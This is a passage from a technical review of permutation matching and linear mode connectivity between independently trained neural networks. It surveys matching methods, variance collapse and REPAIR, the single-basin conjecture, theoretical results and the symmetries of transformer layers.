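the sum of squared differences between paired responses. Shuffling the rows of Z_B doesn't change its overall size, so this is the same as maximizing the total of the entries that P picks out of the matrix Z_A Z_Bᵀ. That matrix plays the role of the similarity table above, and one assignment problem per layer gives the exact optimum. The layers don't affect each other. The method needs inputs but no labels, and part of the training set may be enough. In Singh and Jaggi's version, 25 samples already gave better results than plain averaging.

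Weight matching uses no data at all. It looks for the set of permutations π, one for each hidden layer, that minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights:

‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²,

where θ_A and θ_B are lists of all the weights. This is harder, because reordering a layer changes both its incoming and its outgoing weights, and the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbors. With a single hidden layer it is still an ordinary assignment problem. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They use an approximate method:

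1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a layer at random and hold the order of all other layers fixed.
3. Score each possible pair of neurons by how well both their incoming and their outgoing weights agree.
4. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and reorder it.
5. Go through the remaining layers in the same way, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

In symbols, the score table for layer ℓ is

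W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ,

where the first term compares incoming weights and the second outgoing ones. For the two |x| networks, this gives a total of 0 for leaving the neurons in place and 4 for swapping them. Every change raises the total, and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure must stop. It can stop too early, though, at an ordering that only a simultaneous change to several layers would improve.

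The straight-through estimator targets the loss itself. It looks for the permutation that minimizes the loss of the averaged network,

L(½(θ_A + π(θ_B))).

Gradient descent can't do this directly because permutations are discrete, so the method keeps an auxiliary set of weights that can vary freely. At each step, it uses weight matching to find the permuted copy of B closest to those weights, then computes the loss of the average of A and that copy. It applies the gradient to the auxiliary weights as if they were the permuted copy. The auxiliary weights start out equal to A's, so the first permutation is the one found by weight matching B to A. The method needs the data used to compute the training loss, which for a classifier means labeled examples.

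| Method | Data needed | What it optimizes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-transport fusion | None, or a few hundred unlabeled inputs | Similarity of neurons, one layer at a time | The networks have different widths |
| Activation matching | Unlabeled inputs | Similarity of responses | Representative inputs are available and a fast, exact solution per layer is useful |
| Weight matching | None | Distance between all weights | As a first attempt, or when the training data are private |
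| Straight-through estimator | Training examples with labels | Loss at the midpoint | One pair matters enough to justify a long search for the lowest barrier |

The straight-through estimator gave the lowest barriers in Ainsworth and colleagues' tests, but only by a small margin, and it needed a great deal of computation. Weight matching did about as well as activation matching and was orders of magnitude faster. On one graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 194 seconds for a much wider ResNet-20.

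They also compared weight matching with optimal-transport fusion. On Singh and Jaggi's own VGG-11 networks, the two methods performed similarly, at 86.6% and 86.0%. On ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the averaged network reached 51.0% with weight matching and 1.4% with optimal-transport fusion. Much of that difference seems to come from weight matching's repeated passes, since it reached only about 7% when limited to a single pass.

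Later searches make the choice of permutation continuous instead of discrete. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) describes work that uses the Sinkhorn operator, a smooth approximation to permutations, so that gradient descent can adjust all layers at once.

### Where matching removes the barrier

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and with different data orders. Their results depended heavily on width.

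| Network | Dataset | Width | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, three hidden layers | MNIST | 512 neurons per layer | Zero with all three methods |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | Clearly above zero |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 4 times standard | Low |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | Clearly above zero |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times standard | Zero |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Standard | 67% lower than without matching, but not zero |

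The ResNet-20 result was the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets. It required extremely wide networks. Widening a network 32-fold gives it about a thousand times as many weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The networks also used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals separately for each input, instead of the usual batch normalization, and this change turned out to matter a great deal. Width is still a limit. Kiss and colleagues recently reported that the barriers between ResNet-20 classifiers of standard and double width remain large after weight matching.

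The barrier after matching also depends on how long the networks have trained. For plain networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found a substantial barrier at initialization that fell gradually during training. They list early training and insufficient width among the known failures of their methods. The other failures are VGG networks on MNIST, plain MNIST networks trained with SGD at too low a learning rate or with Adam at too high a one, and ConvNeXt, an image architecture with surprisingly few permutation symmetries. ConvNeXt uses many layers that process each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) separately, which ties the channel order of one layer to that of the next.

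Success is also harder to interpret when networks are very wide. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without matching their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width, the averaged network lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. With weight matching it lost 5.1 points, though both figures varied considerably between pairs. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging also did little harm.

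Their explanation is that each trained network uses only a few directions in each wide layer, and the two networks' directions hardly overlap. The averaged network carries both sets of signals side by side, halving each at every layer. With L layers, the final output is about (½)^L times the sum of the two original outputs, which for five layers is one sixteenth of their mean. The ranking of the classes barely changes, so accuracy stays high, but the outputs are far too unconfident and the loss is high. Multiplying the outputs by a suitable constant brings the loss barrier close to zero as well. A low barrier between two very wide networks therefore doesn't require any correspondence between their neurons. Papers that report a low barrier after matching should also report the barrier without matching, with the same correction to the outputs.

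### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Networks of ordinary width lose signal when averaged even after good matching. Consider a neuron in the first layer of the averaged network. Before the nonlinear step, its signal is exactly the average of the signals X₁ and X₂ of the two neurons it came from. If these have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

Var(½(X₁ + X₂)) = ½(1 + ρ) · Var(X₁).

If the two neurons had learned the same feature, ρ would be 1 and no variance would be lost. Jordan and colleagues found a typical correlation of about 0.4 between matched neurons, which leaves 70% of the variance. In the unmatched |x| networks the correlation is −1, which is why the signal vanished at the midpoint.

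The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance should compound with depth. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, only 8% would remain after seven layers. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 classifiers, the measured variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of that in the original networks. In an averaged plain network with 35 layers, it was almost zero, so the last layers gave nearly the same output for every image. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

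Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each channel in the averaged network until its mean and standard deviation equal the average of the two original values. For a first-layer neuron with ρ = 0.4, it multiplies the signal by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. One version computes all the factors from the original networks with a formula like this. The formula is only approximate beyond the first layer, but it allowed averaged plain networks of up to 27 layers to exceed 90% accuracy on MNIST, up from a limit of 6 layers. The more accurate version inserts temporary batch normalization layers, runs about 5,000 training images through the averaged network to measure its signals, and then folds the corrections into the weights, so the result has the same architecture as the original networks.

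The table gives the accuracy halfway between two matched networks, before and after the correction.

| Network | Dataset | Matching only | Matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
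| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 scored 95.5%, so that barrier had almost disappeared. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 midpoint was still 20 percentage points below the original networks, and the double-width version was 13 points below. For VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the correction and was roughly the same at every depth after it.

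The two ResNet-20 rows reconcile conflicting earlier results. Singh and Jaggi could not reduce the gap below 16 points for ordinary ResNets with a strong matching method, while Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero with several methods, including simple ones. Jordan and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer normalization in Ainsworth's networks. Layer normalization restores the size of the signal at every layer as the network runs, so reductions in signal size can't accumulate. Batch normalization uses stored values when the network runs, so it passes the reductions on. For networks with batch normalization after every convolutional layer, recomputing the stored values is equivalent to applying REPAIR to those layers. Also correcting the output of each residual block raised the ResNet-50 figure from 53.2% to 56.5%.

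REPAIR can't replace matching. Without matching, the correction helped near the two ends of the line but left the midpoint poor. The corrected network also no longer lies on the straight line between the two original ones, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, so a low loss after REPAIR is not linear mode connectivity in the strict sense. The networks can be averaged successfully even though most of their paired neurons are only loosely alike. A correlation of 0.4 means that one neuron in a matched pair predicts only about 16% of the variance in the other.

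### Why weight matching works on weights that stay far apart

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that when weight matching succeeds, it barely brings the two networks closer together, even though its objective is to minimize the distance between them.

| Network | Dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier at the midpoint |
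|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| Plain network | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 122 | 100 | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| Plain network | MNIST | 81 | 65 | 20.3% | −0.03 |

A negative value means the averaged network had a lower loss than the original ones. To check whether the remaining distance was small enough to explain these results, the team estimated each barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends. This estimate should be accurate for nearby networks, but it gave barriers of 3.0 for VGG-11 and 7.5 for ResNet-20, far above the measured values. The matched networks are therefore too far apart for closeness to explain the results.

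The team's explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which expresses a weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Permuting neurons can change the directions but not the singular values. This doesn't prevent the networks from being matched, because the singular values in the hidden layers of networks trained with different seeds turned out to be nearly identical. The networks differ in their directions, and the weight-matching objective most rewards aligning the components with the largest singular values.

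A made-up layer shows how this can work with so little change in distance. Suppose it has one component with a singular value of 10 and 400 with a singular value of 1. If two such layers have no directions in common, the distance between them is √(2 × 500), or 31.6. Lining up the strong component perfectly reduces this to √800, or 28.3, a drop of only 11%. But the two layers now give the same output for any input along the strong direction.

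Ito and colleagues found that real networks resemble this picture. Inputs to the hidden layers lie mostly along the strong directions, so the weak ones contribute little. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the agreement between directions was close to 0 without matching. Weight matching raised it, and more so for components with a singular value above 30% of the largest, but even those reached only about 0.2 in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. However, the agreement on strong components between a plain network and the average it contributed to exceeded 0.8. The account is most convincing for plain networks, since it doesn't explain how such weak agreement is enough in the deeper ones.

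It also suggests why training settings matter. Stronger weight decay and higher learning rates leave a smaller share of the singular values large, so there are fewer directions to line up. This may be why matching failed on MNIST networks trained by SGD with a very low learning rate.

Activation matching produced nearly the same pattern as weight matching, but the straight-through estimator did not. A version of the estimator based on the Sinkhorn operator gave small barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 (0.06 and 0.12) but barely changed the distance or the agreement between directions. It found orderings that happen to have low loss at the midpoint, without pairing the parts of the networks that do similar work.

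In a test with three networks, the team matched B and C to A separately and then measured the barrier between B and C, which had not been optimized directly. This barrier was smaller with weight matching than with the straight-through estimator. A low barrier from the straight-through estimator is therefore weaker evidence that two networks are organized similarly than one from weight matching, and the method is a worse choice for merging three or more networks.

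### Telling a failed search from a real barrier

Any search can miss a good ordering, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledged about theirs. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks at initialization, but they noted that Benzing and colleagues had done so in concurrent work, using an ordering found at the end of training. So a good ordering existed, but a search on the untrained weights did not find it.

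The first check for faults in the procedure is to shuffle a network's neurons at random and match the shuffled copy to the original. The shuffle should leave the outputs unchanged, and the search should recover the original order exactly, as weight matching did within three or four passes in a handful of trials by Ainsworth and colleagues. If the outputs change, the code is treating a permutation as a symmetry when it isn't one. Group normalization is a likely cause, because it normalizes neurons in fixed groups, so moving a neuron to another group changes the function.

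Matching a network to a shuffled copy of itself is easy, so a harder control is useful. Two copies of a network that split late in training share a basin without any matching. Shuffling the neurons of one copy raises the barrier between them, and the search should bring it back down to its original level. A method that fails this control can't support any conclusion about networks trained separately.

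Variance collapse can also cause a barrier between matched networks. After two ResNet-50 classifiers are matched, accuracy at the midpoint between their weights can be below 1%. This doesn't show that the networks have nothing in common, because REPAIR, which corrects the collapse, removes most of the drop in accuracy. It makes sense to report the barrier with and without the correction, since the uncorrected figure measures the whole barrier and the corrected one measures how much remains after variance collapse is addressed.

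After that, the best use of computing time is to search in different ways. Weight matching visits layers in random order, so repeated runs can end at different permutations. Activation matching has a different objective, and the straight-through estimator minimizes the midpoint loss directly. The lowest barrier found by any method is the one to report. If all the methods find barriers of about the same height, they are less likely to have missed a better permutation, but they could all have missed the same one. Training wider networks with the same recipe can also help. A barrier that shrinks steadily with width suggests that the narrow networks lack capacity or that the search works poorly on them, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

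Ainsworth and colleagues built two small classifiers for which no reordering of neurons within layers removes the loss barrier between them. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons and labels a point positive if it lies in the upper left quarter of a square. Both are always right, but one checks the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, while the other does the reverse. Reordering can't align them because it doesn't move neurons between layers. These networks have only four possible reorderings, so all of them can be checked. For networks of realistic width, Ainsworth and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to prove that no good permutation exists.

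## Testing whether every run falls into one basin

A low barrier between one matched pair of networks does not show that every run of a training recipe ends in the same basin. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most runs do. Stated informally, most networks that SGD finds belong to a set in which reordering the neurons can remove the barrier between any two members.

The formal version adds a condition on width. For any network of at least some width h, there is a set S of solutions with two properties. SGD ends in S with high probability, and every network A in S has a reordering Q(A) such that

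barrier(Q(A), B) ≈ 0 for every B in S.

The conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach, because large networks have many other low-loss solutions that ordinary training almost never finds. It also doesn't specify the minimum width h, so a high barrier between narrow networks doesn't contradict it, and no experiment at a single width could refute it.

### The original evidence

Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, some on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They first measured the barrier between pairs of networks without matching them, as the percentage-point rise in training error halfway between the two.

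| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.7 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 79.7 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | 1.6 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

In the two shallow networks, harder tasks gave higher barriers. Widening these networks raised the barrier until they were about large enough to fit the training data, then lowered it. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18 the barrier was close to its maximum on every task, and extra width made no difference.

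Testing the conjecture directly would mean trying every reordering, which is feasible only up to about 16 neurons (2 × 10^13 orderings). The team instead compared real runs with shuffled copies of a single trained network, which satisfy the informal conjecture by construction. If only neuron order separates runs, the barriers between them should resemble those between shuffled copies, and they did across widths, depths and datasets. The resemblance persisted after a search by simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and keeps those that lower the barrier.

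This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated networks and two shuffled copies of one network both have mismatched neurons in the same positions, so averaging could damage both pairs about equally whether or not the unrelated pair has a good permutation. The search also failed on VGG and ResNet, both for separate runs and for shuffled copies. The copies have a perfect permutation that the search missed, so its failure on the runs is not evidence that they lack one. It did remove the barrier in easier cases, between pairs of plain MNIST networks with one hidden layer at every width tested, and with two or four hidden layers at a width of 1,024. It did much worse when it had to match five networks at once. Entezari and colleagues name the size of the search space as their main limitation.

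### One permutation per pair or one per network

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, separate two claims that earlier work had not clearly distinguished. P[B] denotes network B reordered by the permutation P.

- **Weak connectivity:** for every pair A and B there is a permutation P, which may depend on both, such that A and P[B] are linearly connected.
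- **Strong connectivity:** every network A has one permutation P_A of its own, such that P_A[A] and P_B[B] are linearly connected for every pair.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, but not the reverse. Suppose networks A, B and C have two neurons each, so the only possible reordering is a swap. A and B are connected only in their present order, and so are B and C, but A and C are connected only if one of them swaps its neurons. Every pair then has a permutation that connects it. But swapping C's neurons to connect it to A disconnects it from B, and no other combination of swaps connects all three pairs.

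A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Weak connectivity doesn't guarantee such a region, because the copy of C that connects to A may be far from the copy that connects to B. Strong connectivity puts one copy of every network in the same part of weight space, with low loss along every line between them. This still doesn't prove convexity, because three networks form a triangle, and low loss along its sides doesn't guarantee low loss in the middle, where their average lies. The word "basin" also implies that if A shares a basin with B, and B with C, then A should share it with C, which weak connectivity doesn't guarantee.

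The formal conjecture is stricter than either claim, because it reorders A but leaves B as it is. The two |x| networks from the first section satisfy strong connectivity, since swapping the neurons of one makes it identical to the other. But the formal version requires an ordering of A that is connected to both A and B. A has only two orderings, its own and B's, and neither is connected to both networks. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for the formal version. Researchers have mostly tested weak connectivity, sometimes while describing strong connectivity.

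Sharma and colleagues judge that existing evidence supports weak connectivity well for sufficiently wide networks but is lacking for narrow or deep ones. They also found that one permutation can connect many related pairs of networks. They trained two VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10, matched them at the end of training, and applied the same permutation to all their earlier checkpoints. Error along the line between matched checkpoints rose by 3 to 8 percentage points at every stage, compared with about 70 between the finished networks without matching. The permutation also worked for copies that had split from the two networks after about epoch 5, when such copies begin to share a basin. These increases exceed the 2-point margin used in the original spawning experiments, so calling the pairs "connected" is slightly generous.

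Another test gives more direct evidence that the matched neurons have similar functions. Pruning removes a network's smallest weights over several rounds, with retraining after each round. It produces a mask that records which weights to keep. Sharma and colleagues took a mask from one network, applied it to the other after matching their neurons, and retrained the second network. It reached full accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without matching, the mask failed at every level of pruning.

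### Matching three or more networks

To test for strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, permuted A and B separately to match C, and measured the barrier between the permuted A and B. If strong connectivity held and the search found the right permutations, this barrier would be about zero. It fell as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became wider, but remained much higher than when they matched A to B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks, and note that the matching methods may account for part of the remaining barrier.

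Later work supports that suspicion. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, found that search methods designed for two models can fail to bring several models into one basin. Their method, STE-MM, adapts the straight-through estimator to search for all the permutations together, and it produced small barriers between all the matched pairs. As with the two-network version, a permutation chosen to give a low loss need not pair neurons with similar functions.

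Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, propose a weaker structure for networks too narrow for the original conjecture. A star domain has at least one central point that can be joined to every other point in the domain by a straight line that stays inside it. Two ordinary solutions might have a barrier between them, but both would connect to the same central network, the star model. They conjecture that this structure appears at some fraction of the width h that the original conjecture requires, but they don't specify the fraction, so their conjecture is as hard to refute as the original.

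To find a star model, they first trained 50 ordinary networks. At each step they picked one of these at random, picked a random point on the line between it and the candidate star, and adjusted the candidate to lower the loss at that point. They repeated weight matching once per epoch. They then measured the barriers between the finished star and five networks not used in its training. The table gives barriers in training loss.

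| Network | Dataset | Between two ordinary networks | Between the star and a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-18, trained with Adam | CIFAR-10 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.63 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 5.95 | 2.79 |

The barriers were much lower with the star, and adding more source networks lowered them further. But the conjecture requires barriers of about zero, and only the first row comes close. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so a barrier of 1.73 is large. On ImageNet the star's own loss was 1.38, compared with 0.71 for ordinary networks, so it was clearly worse. The star was also specially trained. Its low barriers show that the solutions have a common neighbor, but not that two ordinary runs share a basin.

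### What theory has established

Entezari and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer. Take two such networks with random weights, d inputs and h hidden neurons. For a given input of a standard size, there is very likely a permutation for which the output of the mixed network differs from the same mixture of the two original outputs by at most about

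h^(−1/(2d+4)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This matters for the barrier because common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so mixing two outputs never gives a loss above the weighted average of the original losses. But the bound shrinks extremely slowly. With only 10 inputs, halving it takes 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many neurons.

In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to training by proving that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are, with high probability, linearly connected after a permutation. In their setting, the neurons of both networks behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. Wider networks have more draws, so each neuron in one network is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other. The networks need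 to be wider if the neurons' weights vary in many directions. The bounds for deeper networks assume that the neurons' weights are independent, which training may not preserve.

*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* gives a faster rate for two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. As width grows, the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again. Once the network is wide enough, the barrier shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

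Suppose a linear network, which has no nonlinear step, has two square weight matrices whose product must equal the identity matrix. Neither determinant can be zero, so no path of perfect solutions can connect a solution whose first matrix has a positive determinant to one whose first matrix has a negative determinant. The solutions therefore form two separate pieces. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of the first matrix's determinant, which moves a solution from one piece to the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after suitable permutations, a path of perfect solutions joins any two solutions of such a network with invertible weights. The path may be curved, so this does not prove linear mode connectivity. The theorem in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) does not cover straight lines either.

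None of these proofs covers a deep network trained on real data at an ordinary width.

### Very wide networks without permutations

In the study described in the previous section, Ito and colleagues found that averaging very wide networks worked even without matching. This undermines the common explanation that width helps because wider networks have more permutations to choose from, making a good one more likely to exist. The table gives the midpoint barriers after they rescaled the outputs to correct for low confidence.

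| Network | Width | Dataset | Loss barrier without matching | Loss barrier with weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 16 times standard | MNIST | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Plain network | 16 times standard | Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11 | 16 times standard | CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 times standard | CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

If these small barriers count as zero, the networks satisfy strong connectivity without any reordering. But the averaged network only carries the two original networks' signals side by side, so at this width even strong connectivity is poor evidence that the solutions are the same.

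Ito and colleagues found that the effect disappears when weight decay is too weak, because the weights then use too many directions for the two sets of signals to stay apart. This may partly explain why Entezari and colleagues, who trained without weight decay, saw no benefit from widening VGG-16 and ResNet-18, although their networks were also narrower.

### Symmetries that hold only on the data

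If permutation symmetry is what separates runs, then removing it from the architecture should let them share a basin without matching. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, tested this by replacing each trainable weight matrix W with

F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and F and D are fixed and identical in every run. In one design, D switches off some of each neuron's trainable weights, in a different pattern for each neuron, and F can put fixed random numbers in their place. Swapping two neurons then generally changes the function, so the exact permutation symmetry is gone.

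Removing the symmetry did not by itself make unmatched runs linearly connected. When the fixed numbers were all zero, plain networks on MNIST still had a high barrier between unmatched runs. Treating F + D ⊙ W as the weights of an ordinary network and matching the neurons lowered the barrier about as well as it does in standard networks. Unmatched plain networks became linearly connected only when the fixed numbers were large, and large fixed numbers worked less well for ResNets on CIFAR-10.

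This happens because the data vary in far fewer directions than a network has inputs. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and one neuron receives only the first pixel while another receives only the second. Each neuron can still fill the other's role. But if the second pixel is always a hundred times fainter, the neuron that receives it needs a weight 100 times as large to fill the same role. Training favors small weights, so in every run it tends to give that role to the neuron that receives the brighter pixel. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable when they take the same roles from run to run.

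They confirmed the role of the data with synthetic examples that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions. The networks had 64 neurons and large fixed weights. Halfway between two unmatched networks, training accuracy fell by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively, averaged over only two pairs each. The theory predicts this order. For m neurons and data with k directions, a lower bound on the smallest gap between two neurons' fixed weights, as seen through the data, scales as

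√k · m^(−2/k).

With 64 neurons, this gives about 0.02, 1.0 and 4.4 for the three datasets. The neurons are so crowded in two directions that some pairs are nearly interchangeable. Larger fixed weights keep them apart but also restrict the features the network can learn.

Exact symmetries therefore don't account for all the equivalent solutions that training can reach. Two trained networks may appear to differ only in the order of their units when compared on the training data, yet compute different functions on inputs that vary in directions the training data doesn't.

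### Different optimizers and the scope of the claim

The conjecture concerns SGD, but AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, is the standard optimizer for large networks. Muon, a newer alternative, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that weight decay confines the two optimizers to different regions. If AdamW converges, no weight is larger than 1/w, where w is the strength of the weight decay. With Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

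Zhang and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, the perfect solutions within each optimizer's limits form one connected set. The paths between solutions may be curved, and the proof requires a very large width. For Muon, this width is four times the number of ways a single neuron can divide the training examples into those that activate it and those that don't. At large widths, the AdamW and Muon sets may overlap or lie apart, depending on the data and the weight decay.

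On a dataset constructed for a network with only two neurons, AdamW and Muon end in separate regions of zero loss. Every path between the two regions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. Matching the two networks' neurons can't remove this barrier, because reordering neurons changes neither the size of the weights nor the singular values, so a reordered AdamW solution stays in AdamW's region. This proves that the optimizer alone can put two runs in different basins, but the proof covers only a tiny network built for the purpose. In small GPT-2 language models, a low-loss path with one bend connected AdamW and Muon solutions.

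For ordinary image classifiers, the barrier between runs trained with the same optimizer also depends on which optimizer they use. In Sonthalia and colleagues' experiments, training ResNet-18 with Adam instead of SGD more than tripled the barrier after matching. They also cite studies that link failures of the conjecture to high learning rates, a lack of warm-up and harder tasks.

The evidence supports weak connectivity for SGD-trained networks that are wide for their task, such as plain networks on MNIST and greatly widened ResNets with layer normalization on CIFAR-10. Kiss and colleagues credit REPAIR with extending the result to batch normalization, though the repaired networks no longer lie on the straight line. At ordinary widths, researchers have not found permutations that remove the barrier for ResNet, VGG or DenseNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 or harder tasks. The evidence for strong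 connectivity is more limited and depends on wide networks or a joint search. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that permutations are necessary but not the whole explanation, and suggested that more general linear transformations may relate the layers of separately trained networks.

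## Matching transformers and language models

In a transformer, some of the more general linear transformations that Ainsworth and colleagues had in mind are exact symmetries. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Reordering neurons accounts for the symmetries of the feed-forward layers, but the residual stream and the attention layers have many symmetries that are not reorderings.

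### Rotations, heads and gates

Write a token's residual stream as a row vector x with d entries. Before a layer reads x, a normalization step rescales it. RMSNorm, the simplest version, divides x by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation matrix G (reflections work too),

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G.

Rotating the whole stream therefore leaves the model's function unchanged, as long as every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. The stream can also grow by a factor g, because normalization removes it. In symbols,

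x′ = g·xG,  W_read′ = GᵀW_read,  W_write′ = g·W_writeG.

Most models need preparation before a rotation can be applied, because their normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, remove the gains γ by multiplying them into the next weight matrix W, which becomes diag(γ)W. LayerNorm, another common version of normalization, also subtracts the mean of the entries. For models that use it, Li and Shen subtract the mean from everything the layers write to the residual stream, so that the normalization only has to rescale. Neither step changes the function the model computes.

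A small example shows why permutations can't replace rotations. Network A stores a feature along the direction (1, 0) of a two-number stream, and network B stores the same feature along (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. In each network, one layer writes the feature along its direction and a later layer reads it along the same direction, so the signal has strength 1 if we ignore normalization. The averaged network writes and reads along (0.85, 0.35), and the signal drops to 0.85² + 0.35², or about 0.85. Swapping B's two coordinates leaves (0.71, 0.71) unchanged, so it doesn't help. Rotating B by 45 degrees before averaging restores the full signal. In a stream with hundreds of coordinates, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, and the average keeps about half the signal.

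An attention layer consists of several heads whose outputs add up, so their order is arbitrary. Inside a head, the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K determine how much each token attends to each other token, and the value and output matrices W_V and W_O determine what information passes between them. Only the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O affect the result. For any invertible matrices M and N, the changes

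W_Q′ = W_QM,  W_K′ = W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ,  W_V′ = W_VN,  W_O′ = N⁻¹W_O

cancel out in both products.

Many language models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, and M cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that M can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head of width 64, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding does not affect the value-output symmetry. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a study of model compression, points out that in models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, all the heads in a group must share the same change N.

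Llama-style models also have gated feed-forward layers, which compute

(φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down,

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rescaling rule for these layers: multiply column j of W_up by a constant, divide row j of W_down by the same constant, and leave the gate alone. For example, a gate value of 0.5, a signal of 4 and an outgoing weight of 3 give 6, and so do 0.5, 40 and 0.3. The gate has to stay fixed because φ doesn't scale in proportion to its input.

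Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, an attention layer has no symmetries beyond reordering its heads and the changes inside each head. They know of no complete list of symmetries for a whole deep model, so any matching method may be missing some.

### Learned matching

Theus and colleagues match two transformers in two stages. The first stage uses no data:

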